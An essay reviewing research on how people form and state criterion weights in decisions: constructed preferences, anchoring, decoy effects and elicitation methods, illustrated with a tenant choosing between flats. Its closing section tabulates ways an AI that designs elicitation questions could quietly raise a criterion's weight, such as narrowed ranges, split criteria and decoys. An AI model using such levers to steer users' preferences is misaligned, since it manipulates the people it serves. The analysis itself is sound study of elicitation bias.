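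Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with choices. Their 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and could still look at their earlier choices as they wrote. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from either the old choices or the instructions.

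The model predicted 74% correctly from the choices and 71% from the instructions, a statistically significant but small difference. With no information about the person, it predicted 65%. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy of predictions from the instructions. The difficulty seems to lie in writing the instructions rather than in putting preferences into words at all, because when Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, predictions based on it were 73% correct.

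Ellis and Huang measured how well later choices could be predicted and did not estimate criterion weights, so their result doesn't show that weights inferred from choices are more accurate than weights people state. The test also favours choices, because it treats later choices as the truth. If people give too much weight to a prominent feature whenever they choose, their old choices will share the new ones' bias and predict them better for that reason. Someone whose instructions described a more considered preference than their choices did would count as having communicated badly.

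Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to decide which source the agent should use. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

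## Whether people have stable weights to measure

Suppose the tenant's answers imply 45 euros per kilometre with one method and 60 with another. The methods may be inaccurate, or the tenant may not have a price for a kilometre at all. If she has one, a better method should get closer to it. Otherwise, no method can be accurate, and the analyst is helping her settle on a price while appearing only to record it.

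Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the view that people create their values while answering. The alternatives are that people report existing values with some error, as they would a body temperature, or know them as surely as the multiplication table. Slovic illustrates the three views with a joke about baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as they look, another calls them as they are, and the third, who says "they ain't nothing till I call them", represents the view that values are created during the answer.

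Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that people lack stable weights. In the ski experiments, Huber and colleagues told students exactly what to value, and matching still gave the most important criterion 46% too much weight, so the method distorted a preference that existed. To tell whether people lack stable weights or the methods distort them, we need to know how people's answers change over time, and especially whether practice brings different answers closer together.

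### Labile, discovered or derived

In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), which first appeared in 1980, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that eliciting people's values can create them. They call values labile when people have not worked them out and small changes in a question can move them. A confusing question adds random error, and a question that hints at the right answer adds systematic error. A question can also make a vague feeling look like a firm opinion, and in such cases, they write, "the method becomes the message". The tenant's commute weight of 0.294, for example, would have three decimal places even if she had thought about commuting for only ten seconds.

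Slovic limits the claim about constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It does not cover simple preferences, such as a tenant's preference for paying 900 euros rather than 1,000 for the same flat.

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to make preference reversals disappear, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them, so confused early answers aren't evidence against those preferences. Reversals did eventually vanish in markets with repetition, feedback and penalties, as Plott would expect. But people can avoid a penalty for inconsistency by giving any consistent answers. If the tenant loses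 money whenever her choices and her prices disagree, she can stop the losses by changing either one to fit the other, regardless of which was closer to what she wanted.

People may instead have stable basic values and work out more specific preferences when they need them. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) start from the premise that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they must build specific preferences from more basic values. The tenant may be certain that she wants free evenings and some money left at the end of the month, but never have considered what a kilometre is worth to her. In *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions*, Dickert and Slovic (2011) note that researchers often regard core values as relatively stable even though the preferences people express vary.

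Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, argued in 2008 that preferences are more stable than this. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his article, summarises his complaint that researchers had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, often by choosing the methods most likely to produce an effect. Simonson believes that "inherent" preferences are common and that some lie dormant. Bettman, Luce and Payne replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that it is unclear what an inherent preference is, and that theories of construction never ruled out stability.

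An answer can be stable even if people construct it each time they are asked. The tenant, for example, may work out the same 45 euros from her basic values every time. Bettman and colleagues add that construction can affect how much people enjoy what they get, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If so, even living in the flat is not an independent test of her weights, because the analyst's questions may have changed how much she minds the journey.

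The accounts differ most about tradeoffs that people have rarely made.

| Account | Familiar tradeoff | Unfamiliar tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Labile values | Fairly stable, because experience has already settled the answer | The answer follows the question, and practice may only make people consistent with their first answer |
| Stable preferences, reported with error or discovered | Methods nearly agree | Errors are large at first, but methods agree after practice and feedback |
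| Stable basic values, applied afresh | Methods nearly agree | Methods agree on the direction of each preference and often on the order of the criteria, but not on exchange rates |

A good test would start two groups at different points, let them practise and see whether they end up in the same place.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In a similar experiment, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars. For each of several products, they said whether they would pay that price and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered about $9 on average for an ordinary bottle of wine and $12 for a better one, while those in the highest fifth offered about $28 and $38.

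A social security number carries no information about wine, yet one group offered three times as much as the other. Both groups still offered roughly a third more for the better bottle. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, in which the first answer depends on an arbitrary starting point and later answers keep a sensible relation to the first. Anyone who saw only one person's prices would think they came from settled preferences. The six experiments also covered simple unpleasant experiences, such as listening to an annoying sound, and the effect did not shrink as people became more familiar with what they were pricing. This is evidence against the idea that practice leads people to their real preferences.

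Suppose an early question asks the tenant about paying 100 euros a month to live a kilometre closer, and this raises every value she later states in euros by half. With the full drop in rent at 100, the commute now scores 75 and the shops 30. A kilometre is worth 67.50 euros instead of 45, and the 1,200-euro flat comes out 37.50 euros ahead of the 900-euro flat instead of 75 behind. The commute is still worth 2.5 times as much as the shops, and her answers agree with one another, so a consistency check would not detect the change. An arbitrary first amount in euros would mostly distort the weight of money and leave the other criteria in proportion to one another.

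In preference reversals, too, people's answers are mostly consistent within a method but differ between methods. Slovic describes how Tversky and colleagues traced the source of reversals in 1990. People who had chosen the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one were asked to choose between each bet and a sum of money that fell between the two prices. The choices were circular in only 10% of the reversals. In the other 90%, the choices were consistent with one another but conflicted with the prices. The main cause, in nearly two-thirds of cases, was that people had priced the riskier bet above the sum but then chose the sum over the bet.

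Later experiments have made the anchoring result look less general. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted by Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*, tried to repeat the 2003 procedure and found very weak effects for common goods, whether people were buying or selling, and none for lotteries with two possible outcomes. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, gathered 53 studies of how starting numbers affect the prices people would pay or accept. The early studies found strong and consistent effects, and the later ones weaker and more variable effects. Anchoring of factual estimates, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations, has replicated more reliably. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, contrast its success in large replication projects with the inconsistent results for what people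 would pay.

So the tripled price of wine is probably not typical. The lottery result also fits poorly with the labile view, because most people have less experience pricing lotteries than groceries and should be easier to influence. One possible reply is that an arbitrary number has little room to affect the price of a lottery, which has to lie between its two prizes, while the price of a kilometre has no such limits. Nobody in these experiments was weighting criteria, so the results give no estimate of how far a random starting number would move a weight.

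*Coherent Arbitrariness* also had a sequel, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), named after the scene in which Tom has to whitewash a fence and presents the chore as a rare opportunity. His friends then pay him to let them do it. If people can be unsure whether an activity is a treat or a chore, even the direction of a preference may be open to influence. The direction is rarely in doubt in multi-criteria decisions, since the tenant, for example, already knows that a longer commute is worse.

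### Weights that move while people decide

The effects described so far come from what the analyst does. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) found that weights can also change because people are making up their minds.

Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagined looking for a first job in marketing. They rated how desirable various job features would be, from −5 to +5, and then how important four criteria were, from 0 to 8. The importance question included the best and worst levels of each criterion. After five to ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students received offers from two department stores. Splendor offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid slightly below the industry average and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $40,800 and gave more holiday, but offered a cubicle and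 a 40-minute commute.

The experimenters influenced the decision by placing one store in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. 92% of the students chose Splendor when it had the good location, and 72% chose Bonnie's Best when the locations were swapped. The students then rated the features and criteria again.

After choosing, the two groups differed more than before in the importance they gave to the commute, the office and the holidays. A good location is a reason to choose a job, but it has no bearing on how much an office or a commute matters. Importance generally rose for criteria on which the chosen job was better and fell for those on which it was worse, except for salary. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the desirability ratings and the choice fit together, also rose from −0.22 before the offers to 0.48 afterwards.

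One explanation is that people adjust their preferences to justify a choice they have already made, as cognitive dissonance theory would suggest. A second experiment, with 80 more students, tested this by delaying the choice. There was no difference in location, and the commute to Bonnie's Best was now 35 minutes. The students learned that a corporation might buy one of the stores and cancel its new jobs, so they should wait before deciding. While waiting, they rated everything again, and only then said which job they were leaning toward. After the takeover fell through, they chose a job and rated everything a final time.

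The table shows a combined score, which Simon and colleagues calculated by multiplying desirability by importance. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores favour Splendor. The table leaves out four students whose final choice differed from their earlier leaning.

| Group | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Splendor | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Chose Bonnie's Best | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
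| Gap between the groups | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The gap roughly doubled. About two-thirds of the increase came before anyone had committed to a job, so justifying a past choice can't explain that part. Simon and colleagues propose constraint satisfaction, in which preferences for criteria and for options influence each other until they fit together. A slight leaning towards Splendor makes a short commute seem more important, which strengthens the leaning, and so on until one job is clearly ahead.

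The evidence about weights is weaker than the combined score suggests. Most of the change came from the students who chose Bonnie's Best. In the importance ratings alone, only the rating for the commute changed significantly in the second experiment. The change for the office was close to significant (p = 0.06), but the changes for salary and holidays were not.

However, the desirability ratings also contain information about weights. Suppose that a student who leans towards Splendor comes to see the short commute as better than before and the long one as worse. The difference in value between the two ends of the range has grown, and in the additive model a weight measures that difference. The desirability ratings may be the better evidence, since people who rate importance directly tend to answer partly about the criterion in general. Because the desirability ratings already reflect weights,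 the combined score partly counts the same change twice.

The students' first ratings already leaned towards the job they later chose, and the process strengthened that leaning. Simon and colleagues did not find that it reversed anyone's preferences. They point out that the features left little room for a reversal, because nobody prefers a lower salary.

### How long the shifts last

If a decision changed people's weights permanently, each choice would affect all later ones that involved the same criteria. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) tested this by giving 28 students the job task and asking for ratings again a week later. By then, the students had learned that both stores had moved out of state and that they themselves were looking for work again. The first two rows below show their average importance ratings, and the last row shows the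 ratio between them.

| Criteria | Before the offers | After choosing | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those on which the chosen job was better | 5.70 | 5.90 | 5.16 |
| Those on which the chosen job was worse | 5.70 | 4.57 | 4.75 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.09 |

Simon and colleagues conclude that constructed preferences fade, and the change in weights is consistent with this. Weights depend only on the ratios between ratings, and about 70% of the shift in the ratio had disappeared. In the second row, the criteria that counted against the choice were still almost a point below where they had started, but the other criteria had also fallen below their starting level, perhaps because the students used the scale differently the second time.

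A shift of this size could change which flat the tenant's weights favour. Suppose the 1,200-euro flat is in a street she loves, and she gives her weights just after viewing it. If the commute gains 29% relative to both rent and the shops, a kilometre is worth 58 euros instead of 45. The 1,200-euro flat then narrowly wins on the three criteria, even though the street isn't one of them. A week later a kilometre is worth 49 euros, and the cheaper flat is ahead again. This is a reason to doubt the bottom-up order that Lin tested, in which people evaluate the options before weighting the criteria. They get to see the ranges first, but they also have time to find a favourite.

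Some shifts fade much faster. In a second experiment, 82 students made two job choices in a row and rated the features again ten minutes after the second. The second choice involved new employers that differed in promotion, location, training and whether old friends worked there. The score for how far ratings favoured the chosen employer rose from 0.84 before the offers to 1.56 at the choice, then fell to 1.01. For the first choice, ratings also returned close to their starting level among students who picked Splendor. But among the 63% who picked Bonnie's Best, the score was −0.31 before the offers and still −1.19 about a quarter of an hour later, where negative scores favour Bonnie's Best. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this group, but note that the same kind of shift had faded in the week-long experiment.

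A difference in wording could have made preferences seem to shift and then shift back. The rating questions asked at the time of the choice named the employer ("At Bonnie's Best, you will be given a medium sized cubicle"), while the earlier and later questions did not. Students may have found a cubicle more acceptable when the employer's name reminded them of the higher salary that went with it. In that case, the ratings would have changed with the wording even though the students' preferences had not. The best evidence against this explanation is the group whose ratings stayed shifted after the original wording returned.

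The fading suggests that people have fairly stable preferences to return to, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the labile view. But the lack of a significant difference among 28 students doesn't show that their preferences had fully recovered. The students also had no further use for those preferences, since the jobs no longer existed. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the criteria are new to people, or when people keep thinking about a decision, like someone who regrets buying a car every time they fill it with petrol. A tenant who commutes every day also has many opportunities to reconsider their decision.

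### When a constructed weight carries over

In *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, Shen and Liu (2016) tested whether people reuse weights when the same tradeoff comes up again. In their first experiment, about half of 100 business students chose between two versions of each of six products. The rest chose from the same pairs with a decoy added, an option clearly worse than one of the two versions but not the other. After about five minutes on an unrelated questionnaire, everyone chose again from each original pair plus a compromise halfway between the two versions. Another 18 students made only this last set of choices.

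The whitening toothpaste scored 45% for fresh breath and 75% for whitening, and the breath toothpaste scored the reverse. The decoy scored 45% for breath and 70% for whitening. Switching from the decoy to the breath toothpaste gains 30 points on breath and loses 25 on whitening, while switching from the whitening toothpaste gains 30 and loses 30. The second trade looks poor next to the first, so people may conclude that whitening is worth more to them than they had thought.

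Shen and Liu took choosing the compromise product as a sign of uncertainty, because a product in the middle is a safe choice for people who don't know which criterion they care about more.

| Earlier choices | Chose the compromise, all products | Chose the compromise, toothpaste |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 67% |
| Plain pairs | 47% | 55% |
| Pairs with a decoy | 31% | 31% |

The students seem to have learned a weight from the decoys and used it again. Of those who had picked the option favoured by the decoy, 28% later chose the compromise, compared with 40% of those who had picked the same option from a pair without a decoy. They could have remembered the product rather than the weight. A second experiment used six choices between personal computers, which made this less likely, and found the same result.

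Practice with plain pairs made almost no difference overall (47% against 49%), although choosing between two good options ought to help people discover what they want. People became more certain only when the experimenters had added a decoy, and a decoy favoring the other option would presumably have made them more certain of the opposite. But they practiced very little and did not get the feedback that Plott considers necessary.

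It is also a limited test of weights, because Shen and Liu never asked the students for any. Someone who avoids the compromise could have firmer weights or could be repeating an earlier choice. The effect did not appear for maple syrup, where 31% of each group chose the compromise. The statistical tests also seem to treat each student's six choices as if they came from six different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

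Shen and Liu contrast the job experiments, in which shifts in preference could fade within minutes, with a 2012 study by Sharot and colleagues, in which constructed preferences could last for years. Perhaps people keep an exchange rate when they expect to need it again and drop it when the options disappear, but none of these experiments was designed to compare the two situations.

### Why repeatable weights are not enough

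A simple way to look for stable weights is to ask the same person the same questions twice. This measures random error, which an analyst needs to know before interpreting a small difference between two sets of weights. But high repeatability doesn't show that the person had those weights before being asked, since someone who constructs an answer in response to a question may well construct the same answer the second time.

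Direct rating gives more repeatable weights than point allocation, but Fischer found that these weights hardly change with the range of a criterion. People can give steady answers about how important commuting is in general, but the additive model needs weights that depend on how much commuting time varies among the options.

Asking twice with each of two methods is more informative. Suppose the tenant's answers imply 45 and then 48 euros per kilometre with swing weighting, and 60 and then 57 with the tradeoff procedure. The two answers from each method differ by 3 euros, while the averages of the two methods differ by 12. If the same gap appeared in many people, random error would be a poor explanation, because random errors should average out over many answers. The gap could still come from a biased method, as it did in the ski experiments, or from a preference that depends on the method.

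Practice with feedback could help show whether people have a stable preference to discover. They probably do if groups that started with different elicitation methods come to agree after living with the consequences of their choices, and probably do not if each group becomes more consistent but keeps its own exchange rate between criteria. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the feedback, such as a market price, had led both groups to the same answer.

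### What "the true weight" could mean

If the tenant has a settled preference and reports it with error, her true weight is the number that a perfect method would find, and an answer can be 20% too low. Experiments on bias are usually described this way, and the examples so far have treated 45 euros per kilometre as her true weight. But the idea is hard to test unless researchers can say in advance how to recognise an unbiased answer. Otherwise, they can attribute any conflict between methods to another bias, and no result could show that the tenant had no settled preference.

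If the tenant's values are unstable, she had no weight before the analyst asked. Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, says that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized", because people have goals that they cannot convert into one another. We can then judge a weight only by the standards of the process that produced it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic compare the analyst to an architect who builds a defensible expression of value, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers one. A weight is still bad if the tenant overlooked the range, or if she would reject the exchange rate once she saw it in euros. But two careful analysts could help her reach different weights, and neither analyst would be wrong.

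If only her basic values are stable, they may rule out some weights but still leave more than one possible. The tenant might reject 10 euros per kilometre as absurdly low and 150 as absurdly high, and on reflection find anything between 35 and 55 acceptable. Her true weight is then a range, and a method is inaccurate only when it produces a weight outside that range.

This last account fits the experiments best for unfamiliar tradeoffs. The students in the wine experiment disagreed widely about prices but agreed that the better bottle was worth about a third more. The job seekers' weights shifted to favour the offer they already slightly preferred, then mostly shifted back. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's internet experiment, five methods gave different weights but put the same job first for 69% of participants. However, Pöyhönen and colleagues found that splitting a criterion could change the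 order of the criteria.

It is more reasonable to assume that people have a single true weight when the tradeoff is familiar. A tenant who has moved five times and regretted two of the flats may know quite well what a kilometre is worth to her. Most of the experiments used students and hypothetical decisions, so they probably understate how settled preferences like hers are. But analysts are often called in for new decisions, such as where to put an airport, and the people who give the weights have no such experience to draw on.

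A set of acceptable weights is a problem if different weights in it favour different options. With distance to the shops valued at 45 euros per 100 m, the 900-euro flat beats the 1,200-euro one at every exchange rate below 57.50 euros per kilometre. A tenant who would accept any rate from 35 to 55 euros therefore has a clear best choice without an exact weight. If the more expensive flat cost 1,140 euros instead, the ranking would reverse at 47.50 euros, which is within her range, and the analyst's choice of question could decide where she lived.

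## Procedures designed to make weights more dependable

If people partly build their weights while answering, an analyst can at least help them do so carefully. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, share the view of the analyst as an architect and propose a "building code". The code describes faults that can occur while people construct preferences and offers guidelines for reducing them. On this view, the tenant's commute weight is sound if she considered all her criteria, paid attention to their ranges and weighed them against one another.

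Payne and colleagues add that the code must suit its purpose, whether design or prediction. An analyst helping the tenant choose well should remind her about fares if she has forgotten them. A letting agency trying to predict which flat she will take should not remind her, because nobody will do so when she signs the lease. Long questionnaires can also make predictions worse. In *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue that each extra question supplies information but also leads people to adapt to the task, so they may answer in a way they never would in a real decision.

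Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's (2015) review, *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, goes through the stages of an analysis and lists what can go wrong at each. It can serve as a checklist, though they don't present it as one.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the criteria | People leave out things they care about | Suggest categories, press for more criteria, ask several stakeholders |
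| Choosing a measure for each criterion | A stand-in, such as emissions, gets more weight than the illness it represents | Measure what people care about directly, in natural units if possible |
| Valuing the levels | Answers stay near a starting point, or depend on whether a change looks like a gain or a loss | Assess gains and losses separately |
| Weighting | Weights ignore the ranges, depend on how the list is divided, come out too equal or favour an option the person already wants | Avoid direct ratings of importance, and check weights against tradeoffs |

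To deal with weights that are too equal, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest setting the ranges so that similar weights would be correct. This is harder than it looks, because the analyst would already need to know the decision maker's exchange rates. For the tenant, suitable ranges would be 450 euros of rent, 10 km of commuting and 1,000 m to the shops, since each is worth 450 euros a month to her.

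### Several methods and a reconciliation

According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most decision analysts use a simple method such as swing weighting and check the result with a few tradeoffs. Anderson and Clemen's *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (2013) develops this into a full procedure in which people give weights in more than one way and then resolve the conflicts.

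The procedure starts with training, in which the analyst gives people a set of values to apply in tasks unrelated to their decision. The right answers are known, as in the ski experiments, so the analyst can see whether someone is misusing a method. People then practise on a familiar decision of their own before they turn to the real one. This is more demanding than warning people about a bias, which did little to reduce the bias among the Finnish residents who weighted criteria for a lake.

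Suppose the tenant's swing weights imply 45 euros per kilometre and her tradeoffs imply 60. The analyst points out that 10 km are worth 450 euros by one method and 600 by the other, and asks her about the difference. She might say that she chose 50 as a round number, or that she had forgotten about driving in winter when she gave the scores. An average of 52.50 euros would hide both explanations, and so would the best-worst tradeoff method's compromise if the analyst skipped its consistency check.

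Anderson and Clemen tested the procedure on two managers of oyster habitats to see whether it would remove the prominence effect. The managers' final weights appeared to be free of it. With only two people, the test shows that the procedure can be carried out but is hardly evidence that it works, since the managers might not have shown the effect anyway. Even in a larger sample, removing the effect wouldn't show that the weights had improved. Prominence is a mismatch between choosing and matching, so a procedure that has people remove mismatches will tend to remove it, even if they change the better answer to fit the worse one.

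There is better evidence that using several methods improves predictions. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* reports a large national study in which models that combined answers to different kinds of question consistently predicted choices better than models based on one kind. This supports asking in several ways, but the researchers combined the answers statistically, so the result doesn't show whether people should reconcile their answers themselves.

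### Questions arranged so that biases cancel

In *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020) aim to stop errors from building up in favour of one option by changing the questions people are asked. This doesn't require people to resist a bias or the analyst to correct their answers.

In the Even Swaps method, a person changes an option on one criterion and states what change on another would exactly make up for it. Once all the options are equal on a criterion, that criterion drops out of the comparison. The order of the swaps shouldn't matter, but *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) reports an experiment in which different sequences of swaps systematically led to different outcomes.

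The flat example shows how this can happen. The 1,200-euro flat is 6 km closer to work than the 900-euro one but 100 m further from the shops. At her usual exchange rates, the tenant should prefer the cheaper flat by 75 euros. Suppose that in every swap she gives whatever gets worse 1.4 times its normal weight.

If the analyst uses the cheaper flat as the reference, the tenant has to imagine the 1,200-euro flat 6 km further from work. She sees this as a loss, so she wants 378 euros off the rent instead of 270. Moving the flat 100 m nearer the shops is a gain, but paying for it is a loss of money, so she adds only 32 euros to the rent instead of 45. The flat's equivalent rent is now 854 euros, and it ranks first. The table compares this result with those from two other reference points.

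| Reference point | Adjusted rent, 900-euro flat | Adjusted rent, 1,200-euro flat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 900-euro flat | 900 | 854 | 1,200-euro flat wins by 46 |
| The 1,200-euro flat | 1,030 | 1,200 | 900-euro flat wins by 170 |
| An imaginary flat halfway between them (9 km, 250 m) | 965 | 1,027 | 900-euro flat wins by 62 |

Lahtinen and colleagues call the imaginary flat a virtual reference alternative. Each real flat is better than it on one criterion and worse on the other, so loss aversion biases the comparison in both directions. The remaining error is 13 euros.

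It doesn't help with scale compatibility, the extra weight a criterion gets when people answer in its units. For that, they suggest answering in units of a criterion on which all the options are equal. Suppose both flats have the same floor area and a square metre is worth 15 euros a month to the tenant. A kilometre and 45 euros are then each worth 3 m². If answering in square metres gives floor area one and a half times its proper weight, she will say 2 m² both times, and a kilometre still comes out at 45 euros. This fits the ski experiments, where matching mainly distorted the weight of the criterion people answered in.

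The other two techniques are to change the reference point from one swap to the next and to start again once some options have been eliminated. Starting again removes errors from earlier swaps. Lahtinen and colleagues also suggest it for swing weighting, to cope with range insensitivity, but I expect mixed results because restarting narrows the ranges and relies on people to notice, which they do badly.

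*A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, an earlier version of the work by Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, reports simulations of decision makers who overweighted losses by up to 40% and the criterion in which they gave their answers by 10% to 50%. Half of the settings also included random errors. The standard procedure led to the option an unbiased person would choose in 86% of cases. A virtual reference alternative raised this to 92%, and the best combination of techniques reached 98% but needed about twice as many swaps.

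The simulated people had exactly the two biases that the techniques were designed to offset. In *Simulaatiotutkimus kognitiivisten vinoumien vaikutuksen vähentämisestä Even Swaps –menetelmässä*, a presentation of related simulations, Jenytin (2016) warns against fitting techniques too closely to known biases when there may be others. Jenytin adds that real people may find the procedures too complicated, or be less sure of their answers in units they wouldn't have chosen. The tenant, for example, may well have a better idea of what a kilometre is worth in euros than in square metres.

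### Rankings and intervals

An analyst can also avoid asking for more precision than the person has. The tenant could rank the full moves on her three criteria, or give the commute a range of 40 to 60 points if rent gets 100. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, note that such partial information may not settle a decision at once but can rule out options that are worse than another under all the permitted weights. Salo and Hämäläinen, in *Preference Programming*, show that such methods can do better than conventional analysis when eliciting preferences is costly.

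Let *c* be the tenant's score for the commute and *s* her score for the shops, with rent at 100. In euros a month, the cheaper flat's lead is

$$300 + 2.25\,s - 5.4\,c$$

Her original scores of 50 and 20 give 75 euros, as before. Because the formula is linear, the analyst only has to check the extreme combinations. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) uses the same shortcut to bound the value of options for managing an invasive species.

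| What the tenant states | Worst case for the 900-euro flat | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order: rent, commute, shops | 240 euros behind | 300 euros ahead |
| Commute 40 to 60, shops 10 to 30 | 1.50 euros behind | 151.50 euros ahead |
| Commute 40 to 60, shops 15 to 25 | 9.75 euros ahead | 140.25 euros ahead |

The ranking does not settle the choice. The wider interval for the shops almost does, and it shows the analyst that the next question is whether the move on the shops is worth at least 15 points. If the tenant says it is, the cheaper flat is the better choice, and the analyst does not need to know whether a kilometre is worth 36 euros or 54 to her.

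Analysts sometimes turn a ranking into exact weights by averaging the extreme cases it allows. For three criteria this gives 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111, or about 41 euros per kilometre, close to the tenant's 45. But a tenant who would pay 80 euros ranks the criteria in the same order and also gets 41, because the ranking gives only an order and the formula adds the precision.

Intervals don't remove systematic errors either. If the commute range is halved and the tenant still says "40 to 60", the correct score of 25 lies well outside her interval. Her interval may also be too narrow. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people often give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate unknown quantities. They recommend starting from the extremes, which for weights would mean asking whether 80 points is clearly too many before asking for a best guess.

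### Tested remedies and untested advice

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt conclude that researchers have tested few of the profession's "best practices" in experiments, and *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* repeats their call for controlled tests a decade later. The best-supported remedies, such as swing weighting for range insensitivity and hierarchical weighting for overly equal weights, are mostly partial. Prompting people with categories helps them think of more criteria. Chapman and Johnson found in 1999 that asking people for reasons against an anchor reduced its effect on value judgements, but those judgements weren't criterion weights.

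Some basic claims lack evidence. Morton and Fasolo would like to think that judging options one criterion at a time stops a general liking for an option from influencing every score, but they know of no evidence on this. They also know of no direct test of the claim that direct importance ratings agree with swing weights when a scale runs from "neutral" to "good". That claim matters to anyone who wants to rely on fixed global ranges.

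Researchers know least about people who skew their weights, deliberately or not, to help an option they already want. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence that this happens, and describe tests of remedies for such motives as "a virtually unexplored field". They recommend including stakeholders with opposing views. That seems sensible, but it may only replace one person's skewed weights with weights negotiated among several people.

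### Reconciliation as a source of influence

The tenant's two answers, 45 and 60 euros per kilometre, conflict, but the need for consistency doesn't determine which one she should change. An analyst who asks "are you sure about the 60?" is pushing her towards 45, and towards the cheaper flat. The analyst also decides which conflicts to raise and when to stop. *Path dependence in Operational Research* (Hämäläinen and Lahtinen, 2016) includes the way analysts collect preferences among the steps that can affect a result, and reconciling conflicting answers adds more such steps.

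Many analysts also see guidance as part of their job. Riabacke and colleagues quote the decision analyst French, who wants models to guide people's perceptions "in the direction of an ideal, a consistency, to which they aspire". But not everyone aspires to consistency, and Morton and Fasolo warn that people can find it distressing to learn that their judgements are incoherent, and may reject the analysis. Someone in that position might instead accept the analyst's first suggestion just to finish.

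The person giving the weights can also influence the result. *Comparing electricity generation technologies based on multiple criteria scores* (2021) criticises a survey in which stakeholders revised their preferences in a reconciliation step, because this may have anchored them on their biases and let them keep adjusting until they got the result they had wanted from the start. An analyst could make this harder by hiding the total scores until the weights are final. But if the tenant already has a favourite flat, just as the job seekers had a favourite job while they were still waiting to decide, she can tell which answers help it without seeing the totals.

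I don't think the objection is a reason to give up reconciliation, because the alternatives also involve influence. An analyst who uses only swing weighting has chosen 45 euros for the tenant, and one who averages has chosen 52.50, without her knowing there was a choice to make. Reconciliation at least shows her the conflict. It is safer if the analyst questions both answers equally hard and keeps a record of the original answers. For important problems, Lahtinen (2017) suggests considering two independent processes in parallel. If two analysts who started from different methods helped her reach the same exchange rate, it would be less likely to result from their guidance, unless both had been trained to push in the same direction.

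The tenant can also leave her two answers unreconciled and treat 45 to 60 euros as an interval. If distance to the shops is valued at 45 euros per 100 m, the cheaper flat is then between 75 euros ahead and 15 euros behind. The conflict between her answers could therefore change which flat is better, so she has to think about it. If the other flat cost 1,250 euros, the cheaper one would be at least 35 euros ahead, and the analyst could leave her answers as they were.

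## How an AI system that designs the questions could shift weights

The elicitor makes most of the decisions that affect the tenant's weights before an analyst helps her reconcile her answers. The table shows how an elicitor could use each decision to make the commute count for more.

| Decision | How to raise the commute's weight | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Ask about a short range, such as 5 to 10 km | People lower a weight too little when its range narrows |
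| List of criteria | Divide the commute into travel time, fares and delays | The parts tend to get more weight than the whole |
| Reference criterion | Have her match the commute to the shops instead of the rent | With average weights from Sun and colleagues' experiment, a kilometre is worth 54 euros this way and 41 the other |
| Response format | Have her answer in kilometres instead of euros | A criterion gains weight when people answer in its units |
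| Order | Show her an attractive flat near work before asking for weights | Weights drift towards whatever favours the preferred option |
| Examples | Add a flat that is just as near work but costs more | People can pick up a weight from a decoy and use it again |

None of this requires a lie, and an honest analyst has to make the same decisions.

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Shuffling a list of criteria may change their weights very little. In the survey of AI users that Chen and colleagues analysed, the qualities of a response appeared in random order, and a quality's position changed its stated importance by at most 1.4 points. The positions had no significant joint effect.

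### Questions written for each person

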